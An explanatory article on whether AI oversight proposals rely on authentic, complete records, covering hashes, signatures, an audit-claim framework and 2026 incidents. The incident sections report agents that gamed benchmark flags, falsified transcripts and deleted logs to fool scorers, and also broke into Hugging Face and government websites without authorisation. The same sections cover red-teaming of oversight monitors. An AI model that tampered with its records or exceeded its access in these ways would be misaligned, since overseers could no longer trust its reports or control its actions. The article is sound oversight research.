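# Do AI Oversight Proposals Depend on Authentic Records?

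## What oversight records are, and what makes one authentic

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does to catch errors and misconduct and to decide how far to trust the system. Reviewers are rarely present while the system works, and an AI agent can take thousands of steps in a single task, so reviewers rely on oversight records. An oversight record is any stored account of an AI system's words or actions that someone later uses to judge it. Four approaches to oversight depend heavily on such records.

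In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner based on the transcript. In training, the verdict can serve as the reward that shapes how the systems argue later.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts (its chain of thought) and looks for signs of misbehaviour. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) rank this method among the most valuable tools for monitoring advanced AI. They warn, however, that it is under threat because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

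An audit log is a dated, running list of what a deployed system did. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of keeping one. An auditor uses the log to work out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts these questions at the centre of an audit.

In transcript-based evaluation, testers give an agent trial tasks and read both the score and the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs from each attempt. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that scores alone give too little information, since an agent that understands a bug and an agent that copies the fix from the project's history both pass.

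### One run and its record

An invented example shows what such a record contains. A clerk at a wholesaler asks an AI agent whether the firm has paid invoice 4471. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model, carries out the actions it requests and usually writes the log. The model first writes out its reasoning that it should search the payments database before answering. It then makes a tool call, a request for the harness to run that search. The harness runs the search and returns the output, "no matching payment", and the model tells the clerk that the invoice is unpaid.

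The harness saves the request, reasoning, tool call, output and report to a file. The next morning a monitor reads the file. A monitor is any person or model that reads records to detect misbehaviour. This one checks a single rule: the agent may search freely but may not send money without the clerk's approval.

Real logs contain the same kinds of information, but more of it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the inputs and outputs that make up the transcript, along with timestamps, model names and task descriptions. Agent logs may also include file operations and network requests. Kirgis and colleagues point out that even reconstructing what an agent saw can be difficult, because its instructions can come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider.

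The harness wrote every line of the invoice file, including those attributed to the clerk, the model and the database. When the file attributes a sentence to the model, the monitor's only evidence is the harness's record. This is normal, since *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them.

### Four properties of a record, and the display

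A record is authentic if it comes from its stated writer and its stated event. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *authenticity* similarly, as "the property that data originated from its purported source". Suppose that the harness, while saving the run, adds a line of reasoning that the model never produced, in which the agent declines to make a payment because the clerk has not approved one. The file still contains every real step and all of the model's own reasoning, and nobody has changed it since it was saved. But the added line is not authentic, and it leads the monitor to credit the model with a caution it never expressed. Authenticity also does not guarantee truth. If the payments database is a week out of date, the record of the search is still authentic, but the firm may have paid an invoice that the search showed as unpaid.

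A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since its writer saved it. (Three of the four definitions in NIST's *data integrity* entry cover only unauthorised changes, and the fourth adds accidental ones, so a record can keep its integrity under them when a firm removes customers' names under a stated policy.) Suppose the harness records the invoice run correctly, but someone later edits the file so that the search result reads "paid on 3 March". The file still comes from the right harness and the right run, and no step is missing. But it now shows the model reading one thing and telling the clerk another, so the monitor would probably report a deception that never happened.

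The archivists' dictionary defines *authenticity* to include both creation by the stated creator and freedom from tampering. For AI records it is better to keep the two separate, because they can fail at different times and need different protection. A harness can invent a line when it creates the record, and someone can edit the record later.

A record is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind. Suppose the agent also paid the invoice after its search, but the harness failed to save that call. The five remaining items are genuine and unaltered, and the reasoning among them may be candid. Yet the record wrongly suggests that the agent followed the one rule the monitor has to check.

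*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) borrows a distinction from financial auditing that explains why such gaps are hard to find. Auditors separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event). An auditor can test occurrence by starting from an entry and looking for the event behind it. A missing entry leaves nothing in the record to start from, so to test completeness the auditor has to start from another source, such as the firm's bank statement, and trace each payment back to the record.

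A log can also record an action incompletely. Nian and colleagues distinguish an action that a log covers from one that an auditor can recover from it. A line that reads "payment tool called", with no amount or recipient, covers the payment, but an auditor can learn very little about the payment from it. They also concede that their measure of coverage cannot by itself distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

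Faithfulness applies only to the chain of thought, which is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the clerk's request mentioned an angry supplier demanding payment, and this settled the model's answer before it ran the search. The reasoning in the file mentions only the database. The harness stored that reasoning word for word, nobody edited it and nothing is missing, but it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats cases like this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe two other kinds of unfaithfulness, in which the text may support a computation that it does not describe or may carry hidden content in its choice and order of words.

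Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation. Researchers have not settled how to measure it, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which results on the same data varied with the measure used. If that definition is right, even flawless record-keeping cannot establish that a model's account of its reasoning is faithful. Conversely, a model may write a faithful account, and a later edit to the stored file may destroy it.

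Even when a record has all four properties, the reviewer may see something other than the stored file. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models give users summaries of their reasoning and withhold the raw text, as a deliberate safety choice. Li and colleagues warn that such summaries can drop hedging and changes of mind, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Review software also shortens text. *Transect* (2026), which describes a package for analysing agent transcripts, gives a fixed limit of 800 characters for the task text of sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent assigns work to. In the invoice case, a summary that read "searched for the invoice and reported it unpaid" would hide an unapproved payment even if the harness had logged it. One remedy is to show both versions. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report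 on a misaligned agent printed plain-language interpretations alongside the original chains of thought.

### Hashes and signatures

Two standard cryptographic tools can reveal changes to stored records. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the invoice file would almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edited the search result, its hash would no longer match the one stored with the model's report. The check only works if the person making it has a copy of a hash that the editor could not alter. Otherwise the editor can change the file and recompute the whole chain.

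A digital signature also identifies the signer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature, usually from a hash of the data. Anyone with the public key can verify that the data has not changed and that the holder of the private key signed it. NIST cautions that the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret.

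A seal is a hash chain or signature that reveals later changes to a record. If the harness had signed the invoice file at the end of the run, the file would have failed verification after the evening edit. Verification would not have caught the invented line of reasoning or the missing payment, because the harness introduced both before it signed. A signature identifies who vouches for the file but doesn't show whether the signer recorded the run accurately.

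### Who could corrupt a record

Three parties could corrupt an oversight record. The first is the model under review, which writes part of the record and could also change what the harness wrote if it can edit the harness's files. The second is an outsider who gains access to the stored files or controls a service whose output goes into them. The third is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system. The operator chooses the harness, usually holds the records and may also hold the signing key. It may also have the most to lose from an accurate record, for instance when a regulator or an injured customer asks to see the log.

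The harness does not count as a fourth party, since it is a program whose faults trace back to the people who built it or run it. Some of those faults are accidental. For example, Dai and colleagues found a widely used harness that left tool calls out of its records, though nobody intended to deceive.

Researchers who study the problem still have to trust some of the parties involved. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. They assume that this party may leave actions out of its records but never invents them, and that other teams, such as the one that runs the mail gateway, record accurately. Dai and colleagues allow for a harness that omits, invents or alters entries, but their main method assumes that the operator is honest. They test that assumption separately. Their set-up offers less reassurance to a reader worried about the operator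 than to one worried about a faulty harness.

### Why the assumption is easy to miss

Most proposals assume that their records are authentic without saying so. Dai and colleagues reviewed work that judges agents from their logs, including benchmarks that locate the step where a run failed and studies that score AI judges on their verdicts, and concluded that all of it takes "the record as given". This is often reasonable within a laboratory, because a researcher who runs the agent, writes the log and reads it the same afternoon has little reason to suspect forgery. The assumption becomes risky when the person reading the record was not there when it was made, as is usually the case for an auditor or a regulator.

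Research on chains of thought has examined its records more closely, but mostly for faithfulness and for whether a monitor can use them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, scores whether a human can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring to work: the chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must add something to watching the actions alone. None of these conditions requires the text the monitor reads to be the text the model wrote. Davies and Bearman do not call the list exhaustive, and they leave aside whether the monitor sees all the relevant traffic.

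The first recommendation is that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw, unsummarised reasoning. This would deal with much of the display problem and let outsiders check developers' published scores, but they would still receive the reasoning from the developer.

The literature on audit logs is the main exception. Nian and colleagues make the integrity of the evidence one of five conditions for a sound audit, and call it foundational because an auditor cannot rely on the other four without it. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any way to detect tampering.

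## Writing down which records a proposal trusts

To find out whether an oversight proposal depends on authentic records, a reader first needs to list the records it uses and who writes them. Zhao and colleagues give a procedure for making this list. It starts with a sentence an operator might put in a sales document, such as "a person approves every external email", and turns it into a claim that an outsider could check. They wrote the procedure for deployed agents, but a proposal for debate or chain-of-thought monitoring also makes claims about what someone will find in a record, so a reader can ask its author the same questions.

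The procedure builds on *Auditable Agents*, in which Nian and colleagues, an overlapping group, set out what an auditor needs to judge a single action after the fact. The auditor must be able to reconstruct the action from the record (action recoverability) and tell which stage of the run it belonged to, including any retries or approvals (lifecycle coverage). The auditor must also be able to check mechanically whether the action complied with a stated rule (policy checkability), trace the action to whoever initiated it (responsibility attribution) and show that nobody has altered the record (evidence integrity).

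In their work on policy checkability, Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format omits a field that a rule depends on, no amount of logging can show whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether a person approved a payment. The evidence for the framework is less developed than its definitions. The researchers relied on tools they had built themselves and have not yet audited a deployed system against all five conditions.

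### Turning a statement into a claim

Zhao and colleagues move from one action to a claim about many. They call a claim auditable if its maker specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. The policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and the version in force.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records needed to check it, with the writer of each. The auditor must be able to obtain them.
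4. The decision rule, meaning what the records would have to show for each possible verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at the first item, before anyone opens a log. The writers' names matter because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Fixing the rule early also stops either side from choosing one that suits the records it has already seen. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from professional assurance, where a practitioner accepts an engagement only after asking whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. They left out much of the rest of that practice, including sampling and auditor independence.

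The worked example concerns an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email.

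Three records are relevant to this claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. A customer who had read only the firm's sentence would probably have expected more, and rewriting the claim shows this gap before the audit begins.

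### The three verdicts

A claim that every action met a policy is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. It is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one relevant action broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

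An undecidable verdict does not indicate whether the agent behaved well. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the claim.

### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues examine the March claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E. They constructed all the records as teaching examples and ran no agent.

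In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that someone has set up an approval step. The auditor can learn from this what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, and so cannot determine whether the claim is true.

State B concerns one email, sent on 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log shows the email being sent three seconds later under that grant. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed a hash of the attachment, which matches. Three separately written records agree, so this email complied with P-7. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match the records for all the other deliveries in the same way.

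In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that the user gave in the chat window, but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant covering it. The email broke the policy and contradicts the March claim.

The user may well have approved this email in the everyday sense. But the only evidence is an entry written by the agent's own interface, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. Zhao and colleagues note that the verdict leaves open whether the user meant to send the email and who is legally responsible.

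In State D, the agent's log again lists no grant for an email, but this time the firm has lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The verdict on this email is undecidable.

In state E, the agent's log has a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no grant matching the fourth email, but P-7 governs only what the agent sent. Whether the email violated P-7 is therefore undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows whether the agent sent it.

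The signature helps little here because it authenticates three entries but doesn't show whether there was a fourth. Nobody outside the firm holds an earlier hash of the log, so verification also cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain.

### Why a sealed log cannot show full compliance

State E illustrates a general result that Zhao and colleagues prove. They assume that the audited party (the agent and its team) may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers keep accurate records that the audited party cannot alter. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

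Two possible histories of the same month can leave identical records. In the first, *w*₁, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, *w*₂, it also sent *c* without a grant and left *c* out of its log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second. If *R*(*w*) is the records that history *w* leaves and *f* is the rule, the verdict is *f*(*R*(*w*)). Since *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂), the rule has to return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

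As a corollary, the rule can never return "supported" if a violating action could always have taken place without changing any of the independent records that the rule reads. If the claim is already false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding a violation that the audited party omits gives a second history with the same records, so the lemma applies.

Seals do not reveal omitted actions. Leaving out an action alters none of the entries that the audited party signed, so the signatures still verify and the hash chain is unbroken. A copy of the latest hash held by an outsider also still matches, because it covers only the entries that the party submitted. Without an independent record of the actions, no seal on the audited party's own entries can support a claim of full compliance. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, makes the same observation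 about hash chains and proposes estimating the number of missing actions from several incomplete logs, though the estimate is reliable only if the system's design meets six conditions.

Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and writes every decision to a hash chain. In a control experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it in each of five runs. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out, at least one per run, but every chain still verified.

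Some proposals for audit logs blur the difference between integrity and completeness. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a hash-chained history of a model's development and use, including who approved each release and on what conditions. They write that an auditor who rechecks the chain learns that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". That is accurate, but the stored log may not include everything that happened. They also expect the check to show that nobody has cut the log short. But as Shaw points out, a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes the check, so an auditor would need a recent hash from another source to notice the loss.

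Nian and colleagues' integrity scale has a similar limitation. It runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones, and a log can reach the top grade with half its events missing. They do warn that a signature added later cannot show that the record was unchanged before it was signed.

The argument about missing actions also applies to approvals. If only the audited party records that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it. A confirmation logged by the agent's own interface therefore cannot support the claim that a person approves everything.

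Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. A record cannot settle a question if the answer depends on something the record does not contain, however well the record is sealed. One example is whether a human was able to intervene. A plain action log may have an entry for every action but still not show whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it. Janssen has designed an experiment with three panels of experts to test the idea but has reported no results.

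### Why one exception is enough

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The March claim is about every email, so a single genuine exception makes it false, whatever the missing records contain. In state C, the gateway shows that the email went out, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. The server's log of grants contains no valid grant for that email, so if the log is complete, the claim is false in every history that fits these records.

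This means that incomplete records are still useful for oversight in general. A monitor that sees only the audited party's log can catch the violations recorded there, provided the log or some other complete record has the fields needed to check the rule. It cannot certify that there were no other violations. A proposal for detecting some misconduct can therefore rely on less complete records than one for showing that there was none.

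The condition about the server's log is important, however, because if an authorization server lost a grant in a crash, as Shaw's decision service lost its entries, a compliant email would look exactly like the one in state C. An auditor who relies on the absence of a grant first has to establish that the server's log is complete, and a valid hash chain is not enough to show that.

### What the proofs assume

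The proofs hold given the model, but they apply to a real firm only if the writers treated as independent really are independent and keep accurate records. In the worked example, these writers are other teams in the same firm. The identity team exports the log of grants, and the IT department exports the deliveries. Treating them as independent is reasonable if the doubt is about the agent or the team that runs it. But a regulator who doubts the whole firm would have to count all three writers as part of the audited party. That would leave no independent record, so by the corollary no sound rule could find the claim supported.

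The assumption that the audited party never records an action it did not take can also fail, even when that party is honest. Shaw's main experiments put the decision service through 13 kinds of fault. The service recorded decisions on 287 requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting program had stopped waiting. The entries were accurate records of decisions, but an auditor who read each "allow" as an action would count tool calls that never ran. In the email case, the delivery log protects against this mistake because it records which emails were sent.

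Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a verdict of "supported" is sound either, because the corollaries give only necessary conditions. A real check would also need, for example, a gateway that no email can bypass. Zhao and colleagues do not cover rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, or cases where one agent delegates to another.

They also have not tested the method. They describe a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. There is good reason to think the four items are necessary, but until someone runs this test, there is little evidence about how well auditors would use them.

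### Records for other common claims

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six claims that operators often make. Each claim requires different records and leaves something unknown even when the auditor has all of them.

| Claim | Records that would settle it | What they would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls, matched to the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
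| Every external action is logged | The agent's log, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved grant from the authorization server for each action and its details | What the approver understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that need judgement |
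| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Seals checked against keys and a hash held by another party, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers, or that tampering is impossible |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, a repeatable run, and results for each data source beside a trivial baseline | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

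The group's own benchmark, which scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks need, provides a measured example for the last row. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources, so a buyer who saw only the overall score would learn little about how the rules performed on any one source.

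### A worksheet for any proposal

The worksheet from Zhao and colleagues records the four items of the claim, the verdict, the gaps to fix and whatever stays out of reach. Nian and colleagues offer an "Auditability Card" with six questions, the last of which is what happens when logs are missing. Theodoro suggests asking which programs can start an action, by which routes, and how each log reaches its reviewer. None of these lists covers what the reviewer sees on screen, although a summary can hide an event that the stored file contains.

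The worksheet below combines their questions and adds that one. To use it, a reader first writes down the claim in its four parts, then goes through the table once for each record the claim needs. At every point, the reader names the person, team or program that could change the record. The right-hand column shows answers for the invented invoice agent, assuming that the wholesaler keeps the file on its own server, has not sealed it and would export it for an outside auditor.

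| Point | Questions | The invoice file |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Who or what creates each entry? Does the audited party control it? Which actions could happen without leaving an entry? | The harness writes every line, including the database's reply. A payment that it failed to save would leave no entry. |
| Storing | Who holds the record, and for how long? Who can edit or delete it? If there is a seal, when does it start and who holds the key? | The wholesaler holds it. Anyone with write access to the server could change it unnoticed. |
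| Transmitting | How does the record reach the reader? Who chooses what to send? Which other records travel by the same route? | The wholesaler's staff export it and could leave out a run. |
| Displaying | Does the reader see the original, a summary or a shortened version? Who or what produces it? | The monitor reads the full file. An outside auditor might receive a summary written by the wholesaler's software. |
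| Reading | Who reads the record, and under what rule? Who fixed the rule, and when? Who stores the verdict and could change it? | The monitor applies one rule about payments. The wholesaler chose the rule and keeps the result. |

Three more questions concern the records as a set:

- Does anyone outside the audited party's control keep a record of the same events? For the invoice agent, the firm's bank does.
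- What could all the records lose at once? In one of Theodoro's experiments, two logs passed through relays that failed together, and comparing them revealed very little about what both had missed.
- What will the reader conclude if a record is missing: that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the question is undecidable?

The wholesaler's name appears in every row after the first, and it probably chose the harness as well. A clerk could still learn from the wholesaler's file that the agent had made an unapproved payment, but a regulator could not use the file to establish that the agent had never made one, and would have to start from the bank's records. If a proposal leaves one of the questions unanswered, the reader should assume that it trusts whoever controls the record at that point.

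## Who could corrupt the records, and what has happened so far

The worksheet shows who could change a record, but not whether anyone is likely to. The best public evidence on this comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations and investigators examined the records the agents left. The investigations produced a good deal of evidence about models, less about outsiders, and almost none about outright forgery by operators, who have easier ways to shape what a reader sees.

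Most of these incidents began in tests of the agents' skills. Those tests weren't designed to find out whether agents would falsify their records, so any tampering was unprompted. It is therefore stronger evidence than tampering in an experiment built to provoke misconduct, but weaker than tampering in everyday commercial use would be.

### What a model would need

A model can mislead a reader through its own reasoning and reports without any special access. To falsify the rest of the record, it needs access to the harness or its files, and an agent that can run commands on a computer can get that access much more easily than a chatbot can.

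Safety researchers worry most that a model with aims its developers would reject might corrupt records to hide its behavior from people. A model might also do so for a more ordinary reason, which is to get a good score. If it has learned to pass tests and expects the grader to read its transcript, it has a reason to make the transcript look like a pass. The largest incident of 2026 fits this ordinary motive much better than the first.

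### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

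Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behavior and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

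The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking in. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and expected a model to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool one, including falsifying transcripts.

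Some of them partly succeeded. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record contains a tool call or output that differs from what actually happened. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. In one, a command's recorded output is a different word from the one it should have printed. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They concede that their search missed some cases they already knew about, and that skilled tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They doubt this happened, because they would have expected to find some moderately skilled attempts too.

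Other agents aimed to remove evidence after the fact. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but these were not the transcripts that the investigators later read. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion of transcripts up to 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, but could not rule one out, partly because agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems over the following week. OpenAI acknowledged in late August that in internal tests its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own logs, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026).

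At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% by looser criteria. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain itself, it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought, which often stated openly what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the models may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

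Reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans was rare and weak. The clearest examples concerned the organisations under attack. For instance, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

The narrow motive is only partly reassuring, because an agent that falsifies a transcript to mislead a scorer also leaves a false record for any person who reads it later.

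The agents had trouble with authenticity themselves. Anyone could post on their message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had posted as another by mistake. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published public keys and they had sent a total of 429 signed messages, although one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying it. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a forum post, points out that the investigators' own evidence had no comparable protection. The criticism is fair, but signing the evidence would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because they would have been signed too.

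### The Australian government websites

In September 2026 the Australian government disclosed that OpenAI agents had accessed its websites without permission. The incidents included a June breach of a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agents did not access individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

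Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, then spent 48 hours examining the agents' activity using only public data. Its report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), covers March to September. The agents appear to have started with research tasks, such as looking up prescription statistics, and to have turned to outside services when their restricted environment hindered that work. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports 55 targeted sites and notes that most of the data the agents collected was public.

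Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. The agents used temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours, and private accounts that hid their searches. Majid and colleagues therefore could not rule out, from public information alone, that the agents had reached sensitive data. The firm could not determine whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately. The Straits Times reported in its headline that the agents were covering up their tracks, which suggests more intent than the firm found.

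Intent matters less for judging the record than for judging the model, because a self-deleting inbox removes evidence whatever the reason for opening it. The claim that no agent reached sensitive data is, in Zhao and colleagues' terms, undecidable on the public evidence. OpenAI's transcripts might settle it, but Asymmetric did not have them.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

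Transcripts proved more useful in the incidents at Anthropic. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It found the incidents by reviewing its stored transcripts. A fourth case had come to light by September, when the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no sign in any of the four cases that they had tried to conceal what they did.

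That finding comes from Anthropic, the company that built the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it was also planning an independent review with METR.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a separate incident. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The agents under test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs and included creating fake identities. Deceiving outsiders is different from falsifying the institute's records, but the first warning came from network traffic, which did not depend on the agents' own account of their actions.

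### What experiments add

Experiments show what models or monitoring systems can do under chosen conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do it. In simulations that Anthropic built to explore high-stakes failures, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

In two other tests, people took the model's place. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that a three-week exercise found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. A METR researcher also got past monitors at Anthropic with modest effort, but METR judges in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would also see them planning it.

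### METR's position on observability

In METR's October assessment of the year's incidents, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The incidents were much easier to notice because they left a great deal of evidence in reasoning, logs and other automatic measurements. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

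Rein also argues that these records only help if the agent cannot tamper with them. Developers who see an AI system as a possible adversary should therefore treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as "untrusted input", and the systems that record and display them as "security-critical infrastructure".

"Untrusted input" and "security-critical infrastructure" are terms from software security. Untrusted input is data that may come from an attacker, so a program has to check it before relying on it. If a transcript is untrusted input, a line reporting that a test succeeded is not enough to establish that it did. Security-critical infrastructure is any system whose failure would undermine the protection of everything else, such as the system that checks passwords. Transcript viewers have rarely been treated this way, since most people think of them as a convenience for researchers.

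The two points are compatible, because the first describes today's models and the second is advice about design. The first is harder to establish, because investigators can only study misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so the known incidents necessarily left evidence. The absence of middling attempts, which Wijk and colleagues cite, partly addresses this problem, but it comes from one incident. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught, but this assurance is also limited to what reviewers can notice.

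The evidence may also become scarcer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR's researchers expect rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, to become substantially more robust, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. For now, people only fear that a model will successfully falsify its record to deceive its overseers. But the Hugging Face transcripts show that models can already do some of the technical work this would require, and have done it for another reason.

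### Outsiders

An outsider could reach the stored files with stolen credentials or through a flaw in the storage software. They could also get false content into the record by placing it on a website or in a database that the agent reads. Their motive could be to steal access to models, hide an intrusion or damage a company's reputation.

METR has described two attacks on its own systems, neither of which involved its evaluation agents. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), attackers found a researcher's computer exposed on the internet and stole a key for using publicly available models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff were slow to notice because they were accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages. The usage dashboard also did not show all staff the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its limits, and because the credits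 were free, METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. METR and its security consultant found no damage beyond the stolen key.

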